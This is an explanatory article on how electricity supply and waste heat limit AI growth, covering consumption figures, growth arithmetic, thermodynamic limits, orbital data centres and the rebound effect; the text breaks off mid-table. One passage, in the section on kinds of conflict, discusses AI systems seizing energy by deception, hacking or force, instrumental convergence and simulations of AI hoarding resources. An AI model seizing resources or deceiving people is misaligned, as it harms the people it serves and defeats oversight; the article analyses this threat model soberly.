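# Energy limits on AI growth and the prospect of conflict with people over energy

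## The claim, its steps and the units it needs

Energy limits on artificial intelligence are the limits that electricity supply, and the heat that electricity use produces, place on how much AI people can train and use. AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, which also handle email, video streaming and online banking. In 2025 the world's data centres used 17% more electricity than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Electricity use at AI-focused data centres, built mainly to train or run AI models, rose by 50%. World electricity demand rose by only 3%, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026).

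Growth rates that far apart cannot last, since AI would eventually need more electricity than the world generates. Some writers expect AI to stall, some expect machines and people to compete for energy, and others expect engineers to build AI that uses as little power as a brain.

### The steps of the claim

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) state the claim in its boldest form in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They model energy demand as D(t) = D(0) × e^(rt), where D(0) is demand today, r is the growth rate per year and t is the number of years. They then ask when demand would reach the limit of each energy source. Because demand grows by more each year, even an enormous source would delay the limit only briefly. They put the growth of AI's electricity demand at 15% a year and project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050.

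Their argument, like most of its relatives, has three steps:

1. AI can grow only by drawing ever more power.
2. The supply of power cannot keep pace.
3. The shortage then ends in a slowdown, in conflict with people, or in more efficient designs.

Each step can fail by itself. Whether AI must draw ever more power depends on how fast chips and software improve. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses GCAM, an energy and economy model, to run scenarios to mid-century. In these scenarios, sustained efficiency gains substantially limit growth in electricity use, even as people use more AI. Where the gains slow or level off, rising incomes and AI use outweigh them.

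Whether supply can keep pace is harder to determine, because "supply" may mean everything the planet could provide or only what a utility can connect next year. In a simple model from Orange, the French telecommunications company, world electricity production grows roughly linearly to 2050 while AI's needs grow exponentially, so AI's needs must eventually exceed production. But the model bases its exponential on US figures for two years, 2024 and 2028, and the 2028 figure is a projection. Supply also doesn't have to grow linearly. Infobae reports that Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity over the next ten years, compared with 5,000 over the last ten. For the United States, Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says supply will "probably" keep up, because energy costs little compared with the chips,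 so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power.

A slowdown in AI growth could have causes other than a lack of energy. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Capital could also run short. To attribute a slowdown to energy, one would have to show that power was short while chips and capital were available.

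The three endings can happen together. Suppose that a region runs short of electricity and the price rises. Some planned data centres become unprofitable, so AI grows more slowly there. Households on the same grid pay more, and some of them organise against the next project. Chip designers also have a stronger reason to save energy. Nachtrieb and Smith list higher energy prices, better efficiency and a shift to kinds of computing that use less power among the things that could slow AI's growth before it reaches a physical limit. The IEA already sees signs of all three endings: bottlenecks that make the fastest near-term growth less likely, communities that push back against data centres, and energy use per AI task that has fallen at least tenfold a year. Efficiency can also raise demand, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper (the rebound effect).

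### Four meanings of a clash

Writers who warn of a conflict between AI and people over energy describe at least four different events, and only some of these involve an AI system that has goals.

The mildest form of conflict is over higher electricity bills. A utility builds lines and power stations for a data centre and spreads the cost over all its customers. The economist Paul Krugman describes this case in *AI Is Power-Hungry*, where he writes of "mundane limits to AI's growth" and of consumers who pay the price. The parties are companies, utilities, regulators and households, while the AI is the same kind of load on the grid as an aluminium smelter.

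Official decisions about who gets power are a separate matter because they can hurt people whose bills don't change. A site needs a grid connection, meaning the approval and equipment to draw from the public network. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects were waiting for one, according to IEA figures in Infobae, but that queue includes power plants and storage as well as large consumers, so it doesn't measure AI's demand for power. Officials also decide on curtailment, which means cutting a customer's use for some hours when the grid is short of power. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer data centres a faster connection if they accept such cuts. A government's decision to favour data centres over homes for the sake of national rivalry would also belong in this category, however harsh the result, because people would have made the choice.

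A third possibility is that an automated economy outbids people for energy. If machines did most work, an extra kilowatt-hour might earn more in a data centre than a household could pay for it, and people could lose access to energy without anyone breaking a law. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes an economy that could produce this pressure. Its model takes today's total energy use, subtracts what AI saves by running things more efficiently, and adds what AI consumes. At first, the savings are larger than the consumption. Once AI-managed production reaches several times the size of human-managed production, an unconstrained AI economy expands for its own ends and consumes far more than it saves. The paper's turning points, at roughly three and ten times human production, are illustrations rather than estimates.

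Outbidding households for energy does not require AI systems with aims of their own. A household without shares would face the same energy price whether human shareholders owned every machine and collected every payment, or the AI systems held the money and spent it on their own projects. The two cases differ in who could be persuaded, taxed or voted out.

Only one kind of conflict over energy, in which AI systems seize it through deception, hacking or force, requires a system that pursues a goal against the wishes of the people around it. The usual argument for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, including energy.

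Energy limits have also been used to argue that no such system will appear. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) estimate that an AI well beyond human intelligence would need at least about a thousand times the generating capacity of the United States, and they conclude that an "AI takeover" is highly unlikely any time soon. Their estimate assumes that intelligence requires as much energy as simulating neurons in biological detail. Today's language models do not simulate neurons this way, so the figure does not apply to them.

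### Power, energy and compute

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. Its unit is the watt, one joule per second, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A machine that draws 30 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 262,800 gigawatt-hours, or about 263 terawatt-hours (TWh). News reports often mix up the two units, and the mistake matters because a power station or a data centre rarely runs at its full rating all year.

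Compute is the amount of calculation done. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Training a leading language model now takes around 10^26 FLOP, according to Ostrovsky. A chip's performance per watt is the number of operations per second it delivers for each watt it draws, which equals its operations per joule.

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the natural logarithm (ln) of 2, about 0.693, divided by the continuous growth rate r. To convert a yearly rise of 50% to a continuous rate, take r = ln 1.5, or about 0.405, which gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Growth of 17% a year doubles a quantity in about 4.4 years, and growth of 3% a year takes more than 23 years.

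Nachtrieb and Smith start their 2050 projection by attributing 1.5% of world electricity use to AI, but that is the share of all data centres. AI-focused sites use about a third of it. At the paper's growth rate of 15%, starting from a third as much delays reaching any given level by ln 3 divided by 0.15, or about seven years. However, electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, which would bring the date much closer if it continued. The IEA projects slower growth, with use at these sites tripling between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% a year. The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting point.

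Power, compute and efficiency are tied together by simple bookkeeping:

**growth factor of power = growth factor of compute ÷ growth factor of performance per watt**

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in *AI energy use* that the power needed to train the most advanced models has doubled each year, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware (its performance per watt) has improved by about 40% a year. Compute must therefore have grown by a factor of about 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 a year. If it had grown by a factor of only 1.4, power would have stayed flat.

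The sum assumes that the length of training runs, the share of the site's power used by cooling and other equipment, and how busy the chips are all stay the same from year to year. A run that lasts twice as long does twice as many operations on the same power, but uses twice the energy. The identity also counts operations regardless of what they achieve. Better algorithms get more from each operation, so researchers also use the term "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

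### How much electricity AI uses now

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) divides this by the 31,800 TWh that the world generated and gets about 1.5%. (As a share of the 28,600 TWh that the IEA gives for world consumption, it would be 1.7%.) AI-focused sites used 155 TWh of the 485 TWh, which is about 0.5% of world generation and an average draw of about 18 GW.

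Other estimates are much higher. S&P Global's figure for all data centres in 2025 is 788 TWh, but it includes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out and Our World in Data puts at 150 to 200 TWh. The rest of the gap probably comes from S&P's method, which starts from installed capacity and has to assume how much of it is in use.

Epoch AI uses a different measure for its figure of 30 GW for AI at the end of 2025. Its researchers multiplied the number of AI chips sold by the five largest makers by each chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result is the power needed if every chip ran at full power at once. An earlier projection in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, had put AI capacity for that year at about 21 GW.

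Running 30 GW all year would take 263 TWh, far more than the 155 TWh used at AI-focused sites. Much of the difference arises because capacity grew during the year. If AI capacity doubled from 15 to 30 GW during 2025, it averaged about 22 GW. Using 155 TWh in a year means an average draw of about 18 GW, or about four-fifths of that capacity. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI counts chips wherever they are installed, while the IEA counts whole sites, and some AI work happens in ordinary data centres.

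The same caution applies to two capacity figures from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives 120 GW for data centres of all types, although 485 TWh a year is an average draw of 55 GW. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* gives 17 GW for 93 large AI sites in September 2026. This is close to the 18 GW above by coincidence, since it is the capacity of a selected group of sites nearly a year later.

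| Figure | What it covers | Capacity or use | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485 TWh, 2025 | All data centres, without cryptocurrency mining | Use | IEA |
| 155 TWh, 2025 | AI-focused data centres | Use (about 18 GW on average) | Our World in Data |
| 30 GW, end of 2025 | AI chips sold, all at full power, with overhead | Capacity | Epoch AI |
| 120 GW, 2026 | All data centres | Capacity | Tom's Hardware |
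| 17 GW, September 2026 | 93 large AI sites | Capacity | Asianet Newsable |

Data centres' share of electricity use also varies widely from place to place. They use about 5% of electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data. One place can therefore run short of power while the world as a whole has a surplus.

### The kinds of evidence

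Physical calculations can estimate limits on energy supply in the very long run, such as how much waste heat the planet can radiate away. Estimating when we would reach those limits requires assuming a growth rate. Measurements of efficiency help test whether AI must use ever more power, because efficiency is the divisor in the identity above.

Comparisons between chips and brains bear on the possibility that energy limits might lead to more efficient designs. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, note that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the largest supercomputer draws. Intelligence that uses little power is therefore physically possible, but it is unclear whether engineers can build it.

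The evidence on energy supply over the next few years consists of forecasts and records of what companies are building. The two can differ widely. The IEA checked satellite images of American projects to power data centres with on-site gas turbines and found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. Household bills, connection queues and local politics are evidence about higher prices and official decisions. This evidence concerns companies and governments rather than AI systems with aims.

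Economists have modelled the case where machines outbid people. The results depend heavily on who owns the machines and how much human work the machines replace. For the case where machines seize energy, the evidence consists of philosophical arguments about what a capable agent would seek, along with simulations and incidents that show how current AI systems behave when a resource runs short. In most of these simulations the resource is a number in a program, so hoarding it does not show that an AI system could take over a power station.

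## What physics allows

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips and their supporting equipment could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The world's power stations generate about 31,800 TWh a year, an average of roughly 3,600 GW, or about 120 times as much. If AI's power demand kept doubling, it would reach that level after about seven doublings, a 128-fold increase. It would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, after about 22.5 doublings. How soon AI would reach either level depends on the doubling time.

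| Doubling time | AI draws today's world electricity output | AI draws as much power as all sunlight striking the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2032 | 2048 |
| Two years | 2039 | 2070 |
| Five years | 2060 | 2138 |

The sunlight reaching Earth carries nearly 50,000 times as much power as the world's power stations produce. If AI's energy use doubled every year, it would grow by that factor in less than 16 years.

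The power needed for the largest training runs has roughly doubled each year, but those runs are only part of what AI data centres do. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Kees van Berkel (2026) cites projections in which the capacity companies add for training grows by only 22% a year. He infers that companies will train ever larger models, but fewer of them. The IEA's projection to 2030 is a better guide to the sector as a whole. It implies that AI's electricity use will double about every three years. If that pace continued, AI would use as much electricity in about 2047 as the whole world generates today.

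The table also holds world output fixed. If output grows by 3% a year, the 2060 date moves to about 2070, while the 2032 date moves by only four months.

### The time to any limit

The formula that Nachtrieb and Smith use for demand after t years also gives the time to any limit. Demand reaches a limit L when D(0) × e^(rt) = L. Dividing both sides by D(0) and taking natural logarithms gives:

**t = ln(L ÷ D(0)) ÷ r = k ÷ r**

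The number k depends only on the ratio of the limit to today's demand. Because k is a logarithm, a limit ten times as large adds only 2.3 to it, which is about 15 years at 15% growth. For a stock of fuel, Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when cumulative energy use would equal the stock. In that case k also varies slightly with the growth rate.

They start from 633 exajoules (EJ), humanity's yearly energy use for all purposes. An exajoule is 10^18 joules. Dividing their values of k by two growth rates gives these times:

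| Limit | k at 15% growth | Years at 15% | Years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight striking the Earth | 9.1 | 61 | 303 |
| Waste heat that brings the Earth's surface to boiling point | 10.0 | 67 | 333 |
| All deuterium in the oceans | 22.0 | 147 | 680 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 204 | 1,020 |
| Expansion to other stars at the speed of light | 35.5 | 237 | 1,343 |

Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors might one day use as fuel. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the oceans hold enough to meet energy demand for about 25 billion years at today's level, or for 147 years if demand grows 15% a year.

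Spreading to other stars would not sustain 15% annual growth in energy for long. A civilisation that expands in all directions gains stars in proportion to the volume it occupies, so its radius would have to grow by 5% a year. Once the radius reached 20 light years, the frontier would have to move one light year per year, which is the speed of light.

The algebra is right, but the 67-year figure has a poor starting point. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the recent growth rate of data centres, 15%, to all human energy use. Data centres used 485 TWh (1.75 EJ) in 2025, about 1/360 of the 633 EJ that humanity uses. Growing at 15% from there, they would need ln(360) ÷ 0.15, or about 39 years, to reach humanity's present total. Adding those years to the original 67 puts the boiling point about 106 years away.

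Nachtrieb and Smith also simulate AI's energy demand growing at 15% a year and all other demand growing at 2%. In the simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and the deuterium runs out around 2200.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The rate at which a surface radiates energy rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature (the Stefan–Boltzmann law). Extra heat therefore warms the planet until it radiates energy as fast as it gains it.

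Nachtrieb and Smith ask how much extra heat would bring the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. Their answer of k = 10.0 works only if the Earth's present temperature is about 255 K. The planet as a whole radiates to space at that temperature, mostly from high in the atmosphere, but the surface averages about 288 K because greenhouse gases trap heat below that level. The calculation should therefore start from 288 K, which lowers k to about 9.3 and the time from 67 to 62 years. The change is small because k is a logarithm.

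Boiling is far too generous a limit. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or about 3.8 million EJ a year. Waste heat would equal 1% of that if humanity used only about 60 times as much energy as it does now. By the fourth-power law, 1% more heat raises the surface temperature by about 0.25%, or 0.7 °C, before feedbacks such as extra water vapour add to the warming. At about 600 times present energy use, waste heat would equal 10% of absorbed sunlight and add nearly 7 °C, whereas boiling the surface would take about 11,000 times present use. At 15% growth from the 633 EJ baseline, warming would reach 7 °C after 43 years, about two decades before the surface boiled.

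Data centres are far from this today. Their heat amounts to about one part in two million of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply them is a much more immediate problem.

The waste-heat problem also depends on the source of the energy. Zhu and Zhu point out that solar and wind power redirect heat already arriving from the Sun, whereas fossil fuels and nuclear power add new heat. A civilisation could avoid most of the problem by running on sunlight, but its growth would end when it had used all the sunlight the Earth receives.

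Zhu and Zhu go on to describe four paths for the heat that civilisation gives off:

- **Without AI**, heat output grows exponentially with the economy until it passes the planet's limit and ecosystems collapse.
- **On the "centrist" path**, AI cuts waste and people spend all the savings on more computing, so heat output dips and then returns to about today's level.
- **On the "environmentalist" path**, people keep part of the savings, and heat output settles below today's level.
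- **On the "accelerationist" path**, people spend all the savings and nearly all the remaining room, so heat output climbs almost to the limit.

They recommend staying near the centrist path. They think the accelerationist path leaves no margin for surprises such as a large solar flare, and the environmentalist path leaves humanity too weak to deal with pandemics or asteroid impacts.

The physics behind these paths is mostly standard, but Zhu and Zhu never quantify the planet's limit, so readers can't tell how close any path is to it. Their claim that the Earth's heat outlet is already working near its maximum capacity is misleading, because a warmer planet radiates more heat and the outlet has no fixed maximum. Greenhouse gases make the surface warmer for the same outflow of heat, and the heat from all human energy use equals less than 0.02% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

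Their claims about society are weaker still. They hold that war, bureaucracy and miscommunication are civilisation's great waste of energy, that AI could remove much of this waste, and that halting the growth of intelligence would contradict the nature of life. They measure none of this. The closest they come is a shipping example, in which tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing would find better routes for 40,000 large ships and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They give no source for these figures, and even if the figures are right, saving fuel on shipping routes doesn't show that AI could make diplomacy or management use less energy. The collapse in their scenario without AI also isn't inevitable, because it depends on energy use growing exponentially and on the new energy not coming from sunlight.

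### The least energy a computation needs

More efficient chips would let computing grow without more power or heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that ordinary computers face a limit here too. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states (0 or 1) become one, and the record of which it was is lost. The second law of thermodynamics requires a matching rise in disorder elsewhere, so the computer must give off some heat. The minimum, known as the Landauer limit, is

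**E = k_B × T × ln 2**

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) puts the energy of one switching event in a modern computer at about 10^-17 joules, citing a 2017 source. He calls this about 10,000 times the limit, although dividing the switching energy by the limit gives about 3,500.

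A complete arithmetic operation is much further from the limit than a single switch, because it involves many switches and moves a lot of data. According to van Berkel, a leading rack of AI chips performs about 5 × 10^17 operations a second on 120 kilowatts, or 2.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation. Takahashi estimates that an operation on numbers N bits long loses between N and N log N bits of information. For 16-bit numbers that is 16 to 64 bits, so the rack uses one million to five million times the Landauer minimum. The practical limits of present chip technology would probably stop progress well before chips reached that minimum.

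Even closing the whole gap would not sustain exponential growth for long. If the amount of computing doubled every year on a fixed power supply, it would use up a millionfold efficiency gain in about 20 years.

The gap is wider still when measured by how much a model learns per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, compare two small language models trained on the same text, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model predicts new text better, which saves about 450 million bits when it encodes a billion tokens (words or parts of words). Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training it took an extra 4.4 billion joules, so each extra joule saved about 0.1 bits. The Landauer limit would allow about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. The 0.1 figure depends on their choice of a billion tokens, and they stress that such figures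 are meaningful only under stated conventions, but no reasonable choice would close a gap that large. They attribute the diminishing returns from larger models to algorithms and engineering losses rather than to thermodynamics.

Reversible computing could in principle get below the Landauer limit, because the limit applies only when a computer loses information. For example, a machine that copies a string of bits into blank memory can undo that step because it still has the original, so the limit sets no minimum heat for the copying. Takahashi and Hayashi explain that the heat approaches zero only as the machine runs ever more slowly, and that the machine needs blank memory. Once the memory is full, the machine has to clear some of it to store anything new, and clearing it uses the energy that the copying saved. Takahashi adds that nobody knows when practical machines of this kind might arrive.

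Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that the Earth could support about 10^40 FLOP of computing a year. At 10^23 FLOP a year for each simulated brain, that would run 10^17 virtual workers, roughly ten million times the world's population. They don't show how they arrived at 10^40, but it can be checked against the figures above. Sunlight brings the Earth about 5.5 × 10^24 joules a year. If computers used all of it, they would need to do about 1.8 × 10^15 operations per joule to reach 10^40, around 400 times as many as today's racks. Each operation would still use thousands of times the Landauer minimum, so physics allows that efficiency.

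Using all the sunlight would leave none for plants or people. If computing used energy equal to only 1% of absorbed sunlight, reaching 10^40 FLOP would require chips about 60,000 times as efficient as today's. Those chips would use at most 100 times the Landauer minimum energy per operation.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it very unlikely that physical limits would stop AI from driving "explosive growth", which they define as economic growth of more than 30% a year. On their scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of 1% to 10%. They give a higher probability, 10% to 33%, to the broader objection that some input such as land, energy or capital can't expand fast enough.

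One of their reasons is that people use only about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, so energy use could grow several thousandfold. (Figures in watts elsewhere in their paper imply about 0.1%, but the lower share agrees with the energy figures in Nachtrieb and Smith.) Nachtrieb and Smith start from almost the same ratio but stress how soon growth would reach the limit. The two conclusions are compatible. An economy growing by 30% a year without efficiency gains would be using all of that sunlight in about 35 years. That is a short time for a civilisation, but the economy would by then be thousands of times larger.

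### Data centres in orbit

About one part in two billion of the Sun's light strikes the Earth. Computers in space could collect some of the rest and release their heat away from the planet. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, using the Sun's whole output instead of the Earth's share would let 15% annual growth continue for about 140 more years.

In January 2026, the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to let it launch up to a million solar-powered data-centre satellites. In its application, SpaceX called this the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by their energy use, and a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star.

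The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026 over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists collisions and failed disposal among the concerns. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that the approval covers only radio links for backup and control, and that SpaceX must submit more documents on debris before it can use some of the higher orbits. The company has until November 2033 to get one satellite working and until November 2040 to complete the constellation. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds operate today.

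Other companies have similar plans. *When to compute in space* (2025) describes concepts from Starcloud and Axiom Space. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) adds the Chinese company Adaspace and Google's Project Suncatcher, which could begin launches in 2027. It also describes an application from Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin for 51,600 satellites. The FCC had not yet ruled on that application when it approved SpaceX's, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

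Each SpaceX satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million of them would peak at 250 GW, only about three doublings from the 30 GW that AI had at the end of 2025. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has spoken of launching 100 GW of capacity a year. At that rate, if each satellite lasts about five years, the usual design life in low orbit according to van Berkel, the fleet would level off at 500 GW because new satellites would then only replace old ones. For the fleet to keep growing exponentially, SpaceX would have to launch exponentially more rockets.

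Cooling a computer in space is also harder than the low temperature suggests. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can only radiate it. An ideal panel at 300 K radiates 459 watts per square metre from each side, so a two-sided panel would need about 1.1 square kilometres per gigawatt. Hotter panels radiate more, so at 370 K, the temperature van Berkel assumes, the area falls to about 0.47 square kilometres. SpaceX's design has 110 square metres of two-sided radiator for 250 kilowatts, or 0.44 square kilometres per gigawatt. If the radiators had to handle the full peak load, they would run at about 376 K, just over 100 °C, and the chips would have to be hotter still for heat to flow out of them.

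A more cautious design needs much more area. Slava Turyshev's *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates 2.5 square kilometres of radiator and about 5.6 square kilometres of solar panels per gigawatt. Physics allows structures of that size, but companies would have to launch them, so the case for orbit depends heavily on mass.

Musk's figures imply that an orbital data centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, while Turyshev's imply 34,000 to 59,000. Van Berkel expects Starship, SpaceX's newest rocket, to cut the launch price to $200 per kilogram. At that price, launching a gigawatt data centre would cost $2 billion with Musk's mass and $7 billion to $12 billion with Turyshev's. Building one on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion, so these launch costs wouldn't rule out putting data centres in orbit.

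At today's prices, orbital data centres would cost too much to compete with those on the ground. Turyshev calculates that they could compete only if building and launching them together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Launch alone on a Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket today, costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Lighter designs would cost less to launch. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes placing the chips between the solar cells and the radiator in a single panel, which removes the separate structure for the solar array and much of the wiring.

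Free sunlight in orbit saves less money than one might expect. By van Berkel's figures, electricity for a gigawatt site on the ground costs about $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over a satellite's five-year life. Orbit could also save on cooling equipment and land. Speed may be a bigger advantage. Turyshev notes that data centres on the ground often wait for grid connections and equipment even where there is enough energy.

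Training large models in orbit is also limited by the links between satellites. Training splits one model across hundreds of thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. On the ground, layers of switches connect every rack to every other. In the constellations that van Berkel models, each satellite has laser links to only four or six neighbours. The capacity between two halves of an 8,000-satellite constellation equals about 90 links in a flat formation and about 400 in a cube. For the same number of racks on the ground, it would equal at least 4,000. He concludes that running finished models in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to compete with training on the ground.

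Moving to orbit would still affect the Earth, because satellites burn up when they fall back and leave fine particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by 1.5 °C and affected the ozone hole. Meeting Musk's target of a million tonnes a year would eventually bring down a hundred times as much.

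Exponential growth in computers' energy use has to end, wherever the computers are. Physics doesn't determine when, because it fixes only k. The growth rate r depends on prices, technology and politics, and need not stay at 15% for decades. Growth that levels off in 2035 and growth that continues for a century could look the same in today's data. The calculations also don't show what will end the growth. Nachtrieb and Smith mention one possible cause unrelated to energy, a shortage of human-written text for training, which some experts expect by 2032.

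## Efficiency measurements and growth on a fixed power supply

The growth of AI's power demand depends partly on how much useful work engineers get from each joule. The energy efficiency of chips improves too slowly to offset the growth in compute, but the energy needed for a simple AI task has fallen much faster.

### Chips and the buildings around them

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) compares chips by how many operations on 16-bit numbers they perform per joule. On this measure, the efficiency of leading chips has doubled about every two years. NVIDIA's H100, one of the main AI chips of 2023, reached 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. Chips use less energy to handle shorter numbers, so without a fixed number format, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could be mistaken for better engineering.

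According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the energy efficiency of NVIDIA's flagship chips and Google's own AI chips has improved by 30% to 40% a year since 2016, but the gains are gradually slowing as transistors become harder to shrink. Efficiency gains for computers in general slowed earlier. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 (59% a year), but only every 2.7 years after that (29% a year).

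Epoch AI estimates that graphics processors (GPUs), the most common AI chips, draw about 40% of the power in AI data centres. Operators can also save on cooling and power conversion. The usual measure is a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment draws, which is 1.5 to 1.7 at older sites and 1.1 to 1.2 at the best new ones. Going from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts a site's energy use by a quarter, but an operator can make that saving only once, because the ratio can't fall below 1.

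### Energy per task

The IEA's estimate that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year includes gains from software as well as chips. The most detailed evidence comes from Google, where Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power drawn by the machines that run the Gemini assistant for *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), 33 times less than a year earlier.

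The figure covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and the building's overhead. It leaves out training, the user's own device and the internet connection. A narrower count, like those in many earlier studies, would have given 0.10 Wh. The method matters just as much for other models. Two ways of measuring the same Llama model, from Meta, gave results that differed by a factor of six.

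Google also reports a median, which a small number of very long requests would hardly affect even if they used most of the energy. The 33-fold fall compares usage in two different years, so it reflects changes in the models and prompts as well as better engineering.

Much of the saving comes from the way companies run their models. Batching lets a chip process many users' prompts together, which keeps it busier. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts an answer for a large one to check, so the large model does less work. Some of these gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, which is a good reason not to expect tenfold gains every year. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are a poor guide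 to energy use.

Meanwhile, people have begun to use AI for heavier tasks. The IEA's comparison uses a public benchmark that runs open models under standard conditions and counts only the GPUs' electricity. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie suggests doubling such figures to account for electricity used by the rest of the site.

| Request | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
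| Text from a medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh | GPUs only |
| Text from a large model | 0.31 Wh | GPUs only |
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Site's energy, without training |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot, 2026 | 0.6 Wh | Includes a share of developing the model |
| Task for an agent that also reasons | 50 Wh | GPUs only |

The 0.6 Wh estimate is Ostrovsky's. The IEA assumes that an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out several steps by itself, calls the model four to six times per task. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. An agent that uses a reasoning model takes about a thousand times as much energy as a short answer from a medium-sized model. Generating a video can take hundreds to thousands of times as much energy as a text query.

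### Why the total still rose

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If they had run only tasks whose energy use fell tenfold, they would have run 15 times as many as the year before. According to the IEA, the major AI companies tripled their active users over about the same period, so the average user would have accounted for five times as many tasks.

Chatbot questions can't explain that much electricity. Ritchie repeats the IEA report's calculation that ten billion queries a day, roughly the world's volume of internet searches, would use 3.65 TWh a year at a generous 1 Wh each. That is about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused sites used. Companies don't publish what the rest is for. Ritchie's best guess is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, advertising, translation and office software, with training and video generation taking some of it. In *Key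 questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) argues that projected investment and electricity use make sense only if newer uses such as agents grow very fast. Agents can work while nobody is watching, so human attention no longer limits how much computing people use.

### The rebound effect

The economist William Stanley Jevons described the general problem in *The Coal Question* (1865). More efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so industry found more uses for it and burned more coal. He wrote that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption", a line quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024).

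A simple model shows when this happens. Let x be the energy each task needs and N the number of tasks people run. Suppose that N is proportional to x^(-e), where the constant e is the elasticity of demand: when energy per task falls by 1%, people run about e% more tasks. Total energy is N × x, which is proportional to x^(1-e). If energy per task falls by a factor g, then:

**change in total energy = g^(e-1)**

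For a tenfold fall in energy per task, the results are:

| Elasticity e | Number of tasks | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls to a tenth |
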